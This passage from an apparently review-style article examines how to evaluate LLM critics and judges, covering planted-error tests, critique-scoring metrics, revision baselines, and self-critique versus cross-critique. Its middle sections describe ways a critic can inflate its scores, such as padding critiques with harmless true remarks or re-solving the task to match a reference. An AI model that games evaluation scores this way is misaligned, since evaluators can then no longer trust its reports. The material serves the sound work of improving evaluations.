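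A critic can name the right step without understanding the error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that correctly identified step 2 as the error in a solution to a handshake problem but then changed the answer to 22, when the correct answer was 12. The paper therefore counts a critique as successful only if it identifies the right step and its correction leads to a valid solution. The first requirement makes it harder to succeed by ignoring the response, because a critic that solves the problem from scratch could produce a good correction but would struggle to name the wrong step. The second excludes lucky guesses at the step, since they wouldn't produce a good correction.

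*ProcessBench* warns that some of its human-labeled error locations may be wrong, particularly for olympiad problems, so a critic that disagrees with a label may be right.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a large-scale planted-error test. They had seven judges score whether claims went further than their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Some edits widened a claim, for example by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins. Others made it more forceful, for example by deleting "may". As a control, they also changed format, tone or word order without changing the meaning. Three people who did not know which version had been edited decided whether each edit changed how much the sentence claimed. This left 246 edits that should change a judge's verdict and 96 that should not.

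A judge's invariance is the share of neutral edits that leave its verdict unchanged, and its sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits that change it. Neither measure is enough alone, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would have perfect invariance, and one that changed its verdict after every edit would have perfect sensitivity. To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked them for graded scores and set each judge's cut-off so that its invariance was at least 90%.

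At those settings, invariance averaged 94.5%, but sensitivity averaged only 31.9%, ranging from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Judges detected a stronger quantifier 44.5% of the time and a deleted hedge 21.0% of the time.

The judges therefore often gave the same verdict after a claim had changed significantly. This doesn't show that they were re-solving, because there was no problem to solve. A judge may have read the edited sentence and thought the change too small to affect its score. The experiment also measured only verdicts, so a critique might have mentioned a change that didn't affect the verdict. Still, an unchanged verdict is poor evidence that a judge has read closely.

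The study also shows that control edits can easily go wrong. The model that wrote the neutral edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own. Annotators thought that about two-thirds of the edits in a first batch of 46 had changed what the sentence claimed. Rewriting the prompt three times did not solve the problem, but a program that searched for such phrases cut the share to 10.9%. The annotators still disagreed so often about edits that added length that the team left those edits out.

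None of these studies measured how often a critic solves the task itself instead of judging the response. Measuring this would require running the deletion, swap and planted-error tests on the same critics and comparing both the text of the critiques and the verdicts.

### Telling critics not to solve

Developers now often use the prompt to forbid the critic from re-solving the task. One template in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* contains the instruction "Do NOT solve the problem" alongside a request for the incorrect step. Under a prompt that Zhang and colleagues use as a baseline, the critic must "not re-solve unless a single local derivation is trivially needed" and must not write a fresh solution when the reasoning is wrong or incomplete. It must also use the "Expected Answer" to find errors, but the template supplies only the problem and the solution. A critic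 that followed this instruction literally would have to work out the expected answer itself.

Neither paper compares the same prompt with and without the prohibition, so we don't know whether it works. Zhang and colleagues built a critic that first lists what it will check, without calculating or deciding anything, and then checks one item at a time. When they used it to choose among 128 candidate solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, the chosen solution was correct 77.4% of the time even without software tools, compared with 72.4% for the base model. But they also trained the critic on thousands of examples, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from keeping it to the response.

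There is better evidence that a critic's performance depends on the task it is given. When Khalifa and colleagues asked QwQ to identify the first wrong step before answering yes or no, its F1 score on OlympiadBench rose from 50.6 to 65.4 without further training, but the share of unusable outputs also rose, from 7.9% to 18.3%. Asking for a separate verdict on every step lowered the F1 score to 40.1, so a prompt that mentions the steps more often isn't necessarily better.

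Developers can also require the critic to quote the text it is discussing. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), a model reads other models' reasoning about matching and allocation problems, while a conventional program decides whether that reasoning is correct. The model must copy out passages that show particular features, without inventing any, and leave a field empty if it finds none. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar requirement by numbering the sentences of a source and making the judge cite one for each complaint. False complaints fell about 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. Those citations pointed to the source, but a program could check quotations from the response just as easily, and would catch any complaint about a line that isn't there. It would not catch a critic that quotes a line accurately but misreads it, for example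 by quoting "48/2 = 22" and objecting to the addition when the error is in the division.

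## How the quality of a critique is scored

Many benchmarks score a critic only on its verdicts, not on its written analysis. In *CriticBench* (2024), for example, a critic's score combines its detection rate with the share of its rejections that were justified.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, checked how much this method misses. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique one attempted solution to each of 100 competition mathematics problems from CriticBench, and graduate students judged the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but about a third of those (26.0% of all critiques) missed the real error in a wrong solution or claimed an error in a correct one.

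The check is less informative about wrong verdicts. Under the instructions, a critique with a wrong verdict counted as poor only if its analysis contradicted that verdict. A critique could therefore approve a wrong solution, praise every step and still be rated high quality, which may be why 14.6% of the critiques had a wrong verdict but a good rating.

A critic that only has to pick the better of two responses can be right half the time by guessing, so a correct pick is weak evidence that its critique is good. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that rewarding critics for correct picks also reinforces any unreliable critiques that came with them. Researchers have scored the critique itself by labelling its failures, comparing it with a reference critique, or testing whether it leads to a better answer.

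### Labelling what went wrong

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CriticEval*, tested 35 models on nine tasks, including translation, summarization, mathematics and code. Their annotators drew up a list of the main ways in which the critiques failed. Six of the labels apply to a critique of a single response:

- It misses some of the errors.
- It offers no suggestions for revision, or poor ones.
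- It calls correct content wrong.
- It contains errors of its own.
- It is correct but too complicated.
- It is wordy, repetitive or irrelevant.

A critique that compares two responses can also fail by not really comparing them or by preferring the wrong one. Three more labels apply to revisions that ignore the feedback, improve on the original without matching the reference revision, or contain errors. The last label covers any other failure.

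Critiques of single responses failed most often by missing errors and by giving poor suggestions or none. The most common failure in comparisons was not analyzing the two responses effectively, and in revisions it was falling short of the reference. Critiques that missed errors or made false statements usually got lower scores.

These labels distinguish some failures but group others together. False praise is labelled as missing errors, and so is a useful critique that finds three errors out of four. A vague critique could get either of the first two labels, and neither records how specific it was. A scale running from a bare verdict to a suggested correction would record that. Invented faults have their own label, at least when the critic attacks correct content.

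CriticEval has no label for re-solving, in which the critic works out its own answer without examining the response. An annotator could mark the critique "24 in May, so 72" as missing the error, as irrelevant or as "other", so CriticEval's counts can't show how common re-solving is.

A critic's score depends on the responses it critiques. In Lan and colleagues' data, about 75% of the errors in low-quality responses were obvious, while 48% of those in high-quality responses were subtle. The models' critiques scored an average of 5.14 out of 10 on the low-quality responses and 4.66 on the high-quality ones. A critic tested on good responses may look worse than an equally able critic tested on bad ones, so scores from different sets of responses are hard to compare.

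### Matching claims against a reference critique

A model can do much of the scoring when it has a reference critique. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called MetaCritique, in which GPT-4 writes a reference answer and a reference critique, splits each critique into the smallest statements that make sense on their own, and judges the statements one at a time.

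The simplest way to turn such claims into a score is to count matches. Suppose the reference critique of "48/2 = 22, so 48 + 22 = 70" makes three claims:

1. The figure of 22 for May is wrong.
2. The shop sold 24 clips in May.
3. The total should be 72.

A critic makes four claims: the figure for May is wrong, the total should be 72, the response leaves out April's sales, and the answer has no unit. Two of the four match the reference, so precision is 2/4, or 0.50. They cover two of the reference's three claims, so recall is 2/3, or 0.67. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value:

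F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57

This way of counting treats the true remark about the missing unit the same as the false one about April. Sun and colleagues avoid this by defining precision as the share of claims that are true, whether or not the reference contains them. Three of the four claims are true, so precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.71. A valid point that the reference lacks still doesn't count towards recall. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes recall unsuitable for creative tasks, where good critiques can make very different suggestions.

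Neither version reliably ranks critiques by their usefulness, as a few more examples show.

| Critique | F1, counting only matches | F1, counting all true claims |
|---|---|---|
| The four claims above | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| The same four, plus four true remarks such as "The response uses addition" | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| "24 in May, so 72." | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "The answer is not correct. The reasoning contains a mistake." | 0 | 0 |

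If every true claim counts, a critic can raise its score by padding the critique with harmless descriptions. Re-solving the problem scores highest in both columns, because the reference contains the right figures and a critic can supply those without reading the response.

The vague critique scores zero only because this reference leaves out the obvious claim that the answer is wrong. If that claim were included, the vague critique would cover one claim in four with perfect precision, for an F1 of 0.40 in the second column. Whoever judges the matches also has to decide whether a remark like "the figures need checking" covers a reference claim that 22 is wrong.

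Scorers need a rule for critiques that make no claims, because the precision of an empty critique is 0/0. Its recall on a faulty response is zero. If the scorer counts 0/0 as perfect precision, empty critiques raise a critic's average. If the scorer leaves them out, the average covers only the responses on which the critic made a claim. For correct responses, recall is undefined, because a reference that lists only errors would be empty. Sun and colleagues collected only flawed answers, so their scores can't show how often a critic objects to a correct one.

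A newer version of the score, Li and colleagues' Keypoint-F1, starts from a list of points that a good critique should cover. A model trained on human critiques writes the list. A second model then marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated. With m, u and e as the three counts, the score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it, and padding no longer raises it. But claims outside the list don't affect the score. If the three reference claims above were the list, the critique with four claims would cover two points and miss one, for a score of 4/5, or 0.80. Its false claim about April would not lower the score unless the second model classified it as a misstatement of one of the three points.

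A reference critique also reflects its writer's habits. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of five sources of critiques, the human-written ones had the highest precision (83.2%) but ranked fourth on F1 (64.0%). Auto-J, a small model trained to judge responses, ranked first on F1 (71.1%) with a precision of 76.4%. In their test data, human critiques averaged 3.3 claims, while GPT-4's reference critiques averaged 7.0. A person who named only the main error would have had low recall against those references, even if the critique was useful.

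A critic can even match the reference without looking at the response. *LEDGE* (2026) tested critics that diagnose errors in generated images, using prompts built from fixed templates. A rule that used only the prompt and always proposed the most common correction for that type of task gave exactly the right diagnosis for 49.1% of the faulty images. It also proposed a change to every correct image, so it was right on only 29.4% of the full set, compared with 79.9% for a critic trained on correct diagnoses. Scoring critics only on faulty responses would have hidden much of that difference. Testers can expose such a rule by planting errors, because its output stays the same when the response changes.

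### How far to trust a model as the grader

Lan and colleagues use GPT-4 to score critiques from 1 to 10, with the reference critique fixed at 8. To check this method, they had people score critiques and measured how closely each model's ranking matched the human ranking. On this measure, 100 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Grader | With a reference critique | Without one |
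|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 66.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 39.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 36.9 | 19.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.3 | 16.4 |

People averaged 79.0. The reference made a large difference to the first three graders but hardly any to GPT-3.5-turbo, which may have been too weak to use it. GPT-4-turbo came closer to people when it graded comparisons of two responses (70.3 against 76.6) and revisions (82.1 against 87.0).

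Reliability also varied with the subject. Across the models Lan and colleagues tested, agreement with people averaged 23.1 on critiques of mathematics and code but only 3.1 on critiques from the five language tasks, even with references. Most of those models were weak by today's standards, so the scores are out of date, but the gap is still a reason to check a grader on the kind of critique it will grade.

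Sun and colleagues report much better agreement for MetaCritique. On critiques written by models, its F1 score correlated with human judgement at 0.89, compared with 0.39 for a single overall score from GPT-4. The comparison favours MetaCritique because the "human judgement" was itself an F1 score, based on annotators' labels for the same claims GPT-4 had extracted and using the same references GPT-4 had written. On individual claims, GPT-4 agreed with the student annotators 85–89% of the time, about as often as another student did. These results show that GPT-4 can apply the procedure much as people do, but not that people would find the highest-scoring critiques the most useful.

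These graders date from 2024, but it isn't clear that newer ones grade as well as people do. Cooper and colleagues compared ratings of critiques of arguments and found that GPT-5 disagreed with the reference rater more than other people did. Even a grader whose scores correlate highly with people's ratings overall could consistently overrate vague critiques.

### Testing a critique by the revision

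The revision test treats a critique as useful if a response improves when someone revises it with the critique's help. It doesn't grade the critique's text. Sun and colleagues found that when MetaCritique scored one critique above another, the higher-scoring one tended to lead to the better revision, so the two approaches can agree.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark on this test. It contains 2,093 solutions to problems from eight datasets, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions, and about half of the solutions are correct. When several models had failed on a question, the team chose the strongest model's wrong solution, because its more detailed reasoning gave the critic more to examine. When several had succeeded, the team chose the weakest model's solution, because it was more likely to include doubtful steps and so was harder to judge. The critic examines each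 solution step by step, then writes a corrected version. Its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer.

The table compares these scores with the share of the same questions that each model answered correctly when it had no solution to critique.

| Model | Solving the question directly | Critiquing and correcting a solution |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
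| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |

Tang and colleagues compare the six critics with a baseline of 50%, roughly the share of solutions that were correct at the start. All six beat it, but four would have scored higher by ignoring the solution and answering the question themselves, although for Llama the difference is negligible. o1-mini did better as a critic than when answering directly, but that advantage is also uncertain. It directly solved only 20.1% of one set of college problems, while every other model solved at least 40%, so something as simple as answer formatting may have lowered its direct score.

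All six models scored below 50% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen2.5-72B's corrections were right only 26.8% of the time, so its critiques and corrections did more harm than good. A test that uses only wrong solutions can't detect this harm. When Tang and colleagues ran one, Qwen2.5-72B scored 16.3% on GPQA, which looks like a modest gain from zero.

The team also tried to stop critics from re-solving the problem. The instructions required the critic to keep the steps before the first error and continue from there. A second model checked whether critics had solved the problem first or had avoided the error by substituting their own solution. Experts reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the required format, so the team left the second model's check out of the benchmark. However, the format only shows the order in which a critique is written, and a model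 can still reach its own answer first and then write a critique to fit it.

### Comparing with a second attempt

A model that revises its answer may get it right only because it has tried again. A fair revision test therefore needs a baseline in which the model revises without feedback, like the one Lan and colleagues included.

| Feedback given to the model | Revisions that pass, mathematics and code | Score out of 10, language tasks |
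|---|---|---|
| Human-checked | 43.7% | 7.12 |
| The model's own | 13.0% | 5.48 |
| None | 14.4% | 5.16 |

In mathematics and code, 13.0% of revisions passed when the models used their own feedback, 1.4 points below the baseline in the last row. The feedback therefore added nothing, but the difference is too small to show by itself that it did harm. On the language tasks, the models' own feedback seems to have helped slightly, but a model graded those revisions.

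GPT-4-turbo drafted the human-checked feedback on mathematics and code with access to the correct answers, and people then corrected the drafts. The 43.7% result for human-checked feedback therefore measures what models can do with very good feedback, possibly including the answer itself, rather than how well they would do with comments from an expert who had only read the response.

Lan and colleagues also had two models revise responses using feedback from three sources. On mathematics and code, InternLM2-20B's revisions passed 7.2% of the time with feedback from Llama 2 70B, 10.3% with feedback from InternLM2-20B itself and 50.5% with human-checked feedback. Llama 2 70B's revisions passed 5.3%, 12.5% and 42.3% of the time with the same three sources, in the same order. For both models, pass rates were higher with feedback that the graders had scored higher, but three sources are too few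 to prove much about the graders.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) contains a formula that separates what contributes to a revision's success. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* applies it to a system that rewrites claims flagged as wrong, but it works for any critic whose rejections trigger a revision:

e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d × r_p) + (1 − e₀) × φ × ρ

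Here e₀ and e₁ are the shares of faulty responses before and after revision. r_d is the detection rate, and r_p is the share of detected faulty responses that the revision repairs. φ is the false rejection rate, and ρ is the share of wrongly rejected responses that the revision spoils.

In the earlier table of 100 responses, the critic rejected 30 of the 40 faulty responses and 6 of the 60 correct ones. If a reviser who reads the critiques repairs 15 of the 30 and spoils 2 of the 6, 27 responses are wrong and accuracy rises from 60% to 73%. If the reviser learns only that those 36 responses were rejected, and repairs 9 and again spoils 2, accuracy still rises to 67%. The verdicts and the second attempt therefore account for 7 of the 13 points gained, and the text of the critiques adds only 6.

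This comparison keeps the same rejections and removes only the explanations. A general request to improve every response, like the one Lan and colleagues used, removes the rejections too, so it can't show whether the explanations helped or the reviser only needed to know that something was wrong.

On multiple-choice questions, random guessing provides another baseline. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested revisions guided by an oracle and put the success rate of a random new guess at 33.3%. Claude 3.5 corrected 37.2% of its wrong answers, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17% of theirs, about half the rate expected from guessing. Without that baseline, a developer might think the guidance had worked for all three models.

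### When a revision misrepresents the critique

Even with a good baseline, a revision test measures the critique and the reviser together. A strong reviser can read "the reasoning contains a mistake", find the mistake on its own and produce a correct answer. It can also ignore a false objection. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a test on olympiad problems in which the reviser kept its correct answer after 15 of 18 false rejections, so most of the critic's false rejections did not affect the final answers. Running the same critiques through both a weak and a strong reviser would show how much the reviser contributed.

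A critique can also score well by giving the answer. "The answer is 72" explains nothing, but a reviser can copy it and be correct. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, revisions repaired 80–97% of the flagged errors when the chemistry system supplied the correct value from a reference. If the system only flagged the error, the repair rate would fall to the model's unaided success rate on a retry, which is close to zero for obscure facts that the model never learned.

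Supplying a correction is part of a good critique, so a tester can't just forbid it. One remedy would be to include a baseline in which the reviser sees the critic's final answer but none of its criticism. If the full critique doesn't lead to better revisions than this baseline, the test gives no evidence that the criticism was useful. Another remedy would be to delete the final answer from the critique before the revision, but in a problem as short as the clips one, that could also remove the useful part.

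The opposite mistake is to blame a critique that nobody used. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organizing agents on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. One was a pipeline in which one agent planned, a second solved the problem and a third reviewed the solution. The other was a discussion group in which three agents worked on a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission.

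| | Pipeline | Discussion group |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but the solver usually kept its old answer. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the previous one. A revision test would have given that critique no credit, because the submitted answer didn't change.

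Part of the difference comes from the rules, since the discussion group revises its shared answer as it goes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents in a pipeline are inherently less responsive to feedback. The pipeline's resistance to change also had a benefit, because it kept a correct answer after 92% of false alarms, compared with 71% for the group.

When Yang and colleagues then required the pipeline's solver to acknowledge each critique, the share of useful critiques that changed the answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the share of problems solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. An acknowledgement is therefore poor evidence that a reviser has used a critique. Testers should record whether the critique was right, whether the answer changed and whether the new answer was correct.

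When a model changes its answer, the new answer is often wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied models that reviewed their own answers or debated with copies of themselves, on four sets of mathematics and science questions. Across 14 combinations of model, question set and method, 53–94% of changed answers were wrong. The highest rate came from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on school-level word problems, and the lowest from Gemini 2.5 Flash on graduate-level science questions.

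These rates don't measure how good the critiques were, because Nilayam and colleagues did not score any written criticism. They counted any change of answer as a "detection", including changes caused by recalculation or chance. A wrong new answer could have followed a bad critique, a good critique that the reviser misunderstood, or no critique at all.

Accuracy can also rise when most changes lead to wrong answers, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower it. When GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, 84% of its changes led to a wrong answer. Its accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2% because the remaining changes were corrections. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on the word problems fell from 42% to 33%.

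Because each score is blind to different failures, a developer who wants to measure a particular one has to choose the score accordingly.

| Failure | Verdict | Failure labels | Claims against a reference | Revision test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False praise | Catches it | Catch it, but merge it with partly complete critiques | Catches it through low recall | Catches it if the response stays wrong |
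| Invented fault, correct response | Catches it if the critic rejects the response | Catch it | Misses it if the test set has only faulty responses | Catches it only if the reviser follows the advice and spoils the answer |
| Invented fault, faulty response | Misses it | Catch it | Lowers precision, but Keypoint-F1 can miss it | Misses it if the reviser finds the real error |
| Vague critique | Misses it | Catch it only as missed errors or poor suggestions | Usually catches it through low recall | Catches it only against a baseline with the same verdict and no text |
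| Re-solving | Misses it if the critic's answer is right | Have no label for it | Can reward it if the reference includes the right answer | Can reward it if the critic's answer is right |

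## When the critic wrote the answer itself

Developers often use one model as both author and critic because a second model adds cost and complexity. Self-critique is likely to fail differently from cross-critique for two main reasons. First, the model may approve an answer because it reads like something the model would write, which researchers call self-preference. Second, the model may repeat the error that produced the answer. If it calculated half of 48 as 22 when answering the question about the clips, it may do so again when checking.

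Both explanations predict that a model will approve too many of its own wrong answers, so we can't use this result alone to decide between them. They make different predictions about other responses.

| Response being judged | If the critic favours its own text | If the critic repeats its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer, with an error it would repeat | Approves too readily | Approves too readily |
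| Another model's answer, with the same error | No special leniency | Approves too readily |
| Its own answer, with a planted error it would not repeat | Approves too readily | No special leniency |

To test whether a critic judges its own answers differently, an experiment has to keep the question and the error the same while changing the author. Comparing the critic's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on others' isn't enough. The critic's answers may really be better, which is why *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of their quality. The critic's wrong answers also come from questions it failed to solve, and it will probably find answers to those questions hard to judge no matter who wrote them.

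### The first negative results

Early studies showed that self-critique could do harm, but they didn't show that it was worse than cross-critique. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again with no outside feedback, which usually lowered accuracy.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
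|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school word problems | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school word problems | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, school word problems | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier work reported gains on the same kinds of question because it used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. That rule prevents a model from revising a correct answer, and on multiple-choice questions it gives the model another guess whenever it is wrong. When Huang and colleagues applied the rule, GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% on the commonsense questions.

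The wording of the review prompt also affected accuracy. After one review, Llama 2 answered 43.5% of word problems correctly when the prompt asked for "any serious problems" and 58.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain. The same change lowered accuracy on commonsense questions from 37.5% to 24.0%, so neither prompt was better for both kinds of question.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. GPT-4 checked its own answer and tried again for up to 15 rounds, stopping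 when it approved an answer.

| Task | False approval rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, self-critique loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% |

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected almost everything, and it rejected correct colourings slightly more often than faulty ones. Its d′, the measure of discernment introduced earlier, works out at about −0.2, where 0 is guessing. It often invented faults, claiming in 256 of 500 cases that two unconnected points were connected.

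These error rates are weak evidence of how GPT-4 treats its own work, because it wrote only 100 of the 500 colourings and the researchers constructed the rest. GPT-4 was a harsh critic of graph colourings in general. Only 18 of its own colourings were correct, so at least 95 of the 113 correct colourings it rejected were the researchers'.

Stechly and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's criticism with a program that always gave the right verdict. Accuracy on graph colouring rose to 38% when the feedback was only "wrong", 37% when it included the first error and 34% when it listed every error. Accuracy reached 40% when GPT-4 was asked the original question up to 15 times without feedback and the program picked out a correct answer. A reliable verdict therefore helped GPT-4 more than a detailed critique did.

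### Comparing relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues made the comparison that these studies lacked. They used 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Sixteen were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other 21 had received further training. Their nine question sets covered logic formulas, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science and two areas of general knowledge.

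Each critic received a question and an answer, reasoned about the answer and returned a verdict. The answer came from the critic itself, another model in its family or a model from a different family. The prompt always called the answer a "student's", so it didn't identify the critic's own answers.

Verifier gain is the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers a critic accepts. It was smallest when models critiqued their own answers, somewhat larger when the critic was another model from the same family, and largest when the critic came from a different family. Verifier gain closely predicted the actual improvements when 12 models solved problems and checked one another's answers, making up to ten attempts at each problem until the critic accepted one.

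However, the comparison of gains partly reflects how accurate the answering models were. A critic that catches 75% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones raises accuracy by 24 points if the answering model is right 60% of the time, but by only 7 points if it is right 90% of the time. A strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement, while many of the other models it judges are weaker.

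The false approval rates are better evidence, because they don't depend directly on how many answers are wrong. Models that were better at solving the problems approved a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Some of this could still be because a strong model's remaining errors are subtler.

Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the text into lists of numbers and comparing them. The more a critic's solutions resembled the author's, the more of the author's wrong answers it accepted. But solutions can look alike because they share a style or a mistake, so this result fits both explanations.

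They also suggest that self-critique may add little to the newest of these models simply because those models already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions and DeepSeek in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases don't prove that a model checked anything, but if it did, it had already corrected the errors it could detect, and the remaining wrong answers are those it is least able to recognize.

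Critics from other models also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Self-critique helped little on any of the nine sets.

### The same wrong answer from another author

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested self-preference more directly. They had a judge choose between its own wrong or inferior answer and a better one from another model. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. If the judge favours its own text, it should choose the bad answer less often after the swap.

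The table shows the average probability that a judge chose the bad answer. The last column follows from the differences Roytburg and colleagues report.

| Judge and questions | Its own bad answer | Another model's bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general knowledge | 18.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% |

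Only Qwen2.5-72B clearly favoured itself. GPT-4 and the small Llama model chose other models' bad answers more often than their own. Over 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of what earlier methods counted as self-preference also appeared when the judge's own answer was not involved. The rest varied between models, and several of the larger Qwen models favoured their own answers on more than one set of questions.

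Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, which nearly holds the error fixed while changing the author. The results were similar but less precise. They suggest that a judge often picks its own bad answer because it can't judge the question, not because of who wrote the answer. They don't prove that the judge repeats a particular mistake, because an unsure judge would also pick many bad answers. The test also measured choices between two answers, not how often a critic approves a single wrong one.

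*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a large effect of authorship by comparing how models respond to the same error in their own output and in text from outside. Across 14 open models, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, a measure of the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch but left uncorrected in its own output. Ignorance can't explain this, because the error was the same in both places. Self-preference is one possible explanation, but a model that is continuing its own text may also not start a check. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" to the output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. A critic is instructed to check, so the result is more relevant to models that correct themselves while writing than to a separate review.

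Hiding the author's name does little to prevent self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced the effect by about 8%. Judges also favoured other answers from their own model family about as much as their own. This is evidence against the explanation that a model recognizes and protects its own answers in particular. Models in the same family could instead write in a similar style or make the same factual mistakes.

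### How independent is another model?

If shared errors are the problem, a different model helps only as far as its errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially when the models share a developer or base architecture or are individually accurate. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that on one leaderboard in that study, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rate is between the 30% and 80% used earlier to show how coinciding errors weaken a critic that compares final answers.

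The overlap in errors also reduces the value of adding more critics. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

Song tested whether a second model finds different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and each contained five planted errors. When Claude reviewed them twice in separate fresh sessions, both reviews found about 52% of the errors that either found. The overlap was 46% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two Claude reviews.

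This doesn't show that the mixture itself helped. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also could not verify the Claude records against raw output, and nobody manually checked the program that matched findings to errors.

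The planted errors limit the study in another way. Song's logs indicate that Claude inserted them on instruction, in separate sessions. They were therefore not mistakes Claude had made unknowingly, the kind it should be most likely to repeat when checking.

### A self-critic that was too harsh

Tanveer tested critics on mistakes a model had made naturally. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which wrote the solutions in every condition, attempted 100 olympiad problems once each and got 52 right. Three critics then reviewed the same solutions: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b from another model family, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. If a critic rejected a solution, the model that wrote it received the critique and revised once.

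| Critic | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 52% |
| The author itself | 85% (41 of 48) | 35% (18 of 52) | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% (27 of 48) | 2% (1 of 52) | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% (2 of 48) | 0% (0 of 52) | 52% |

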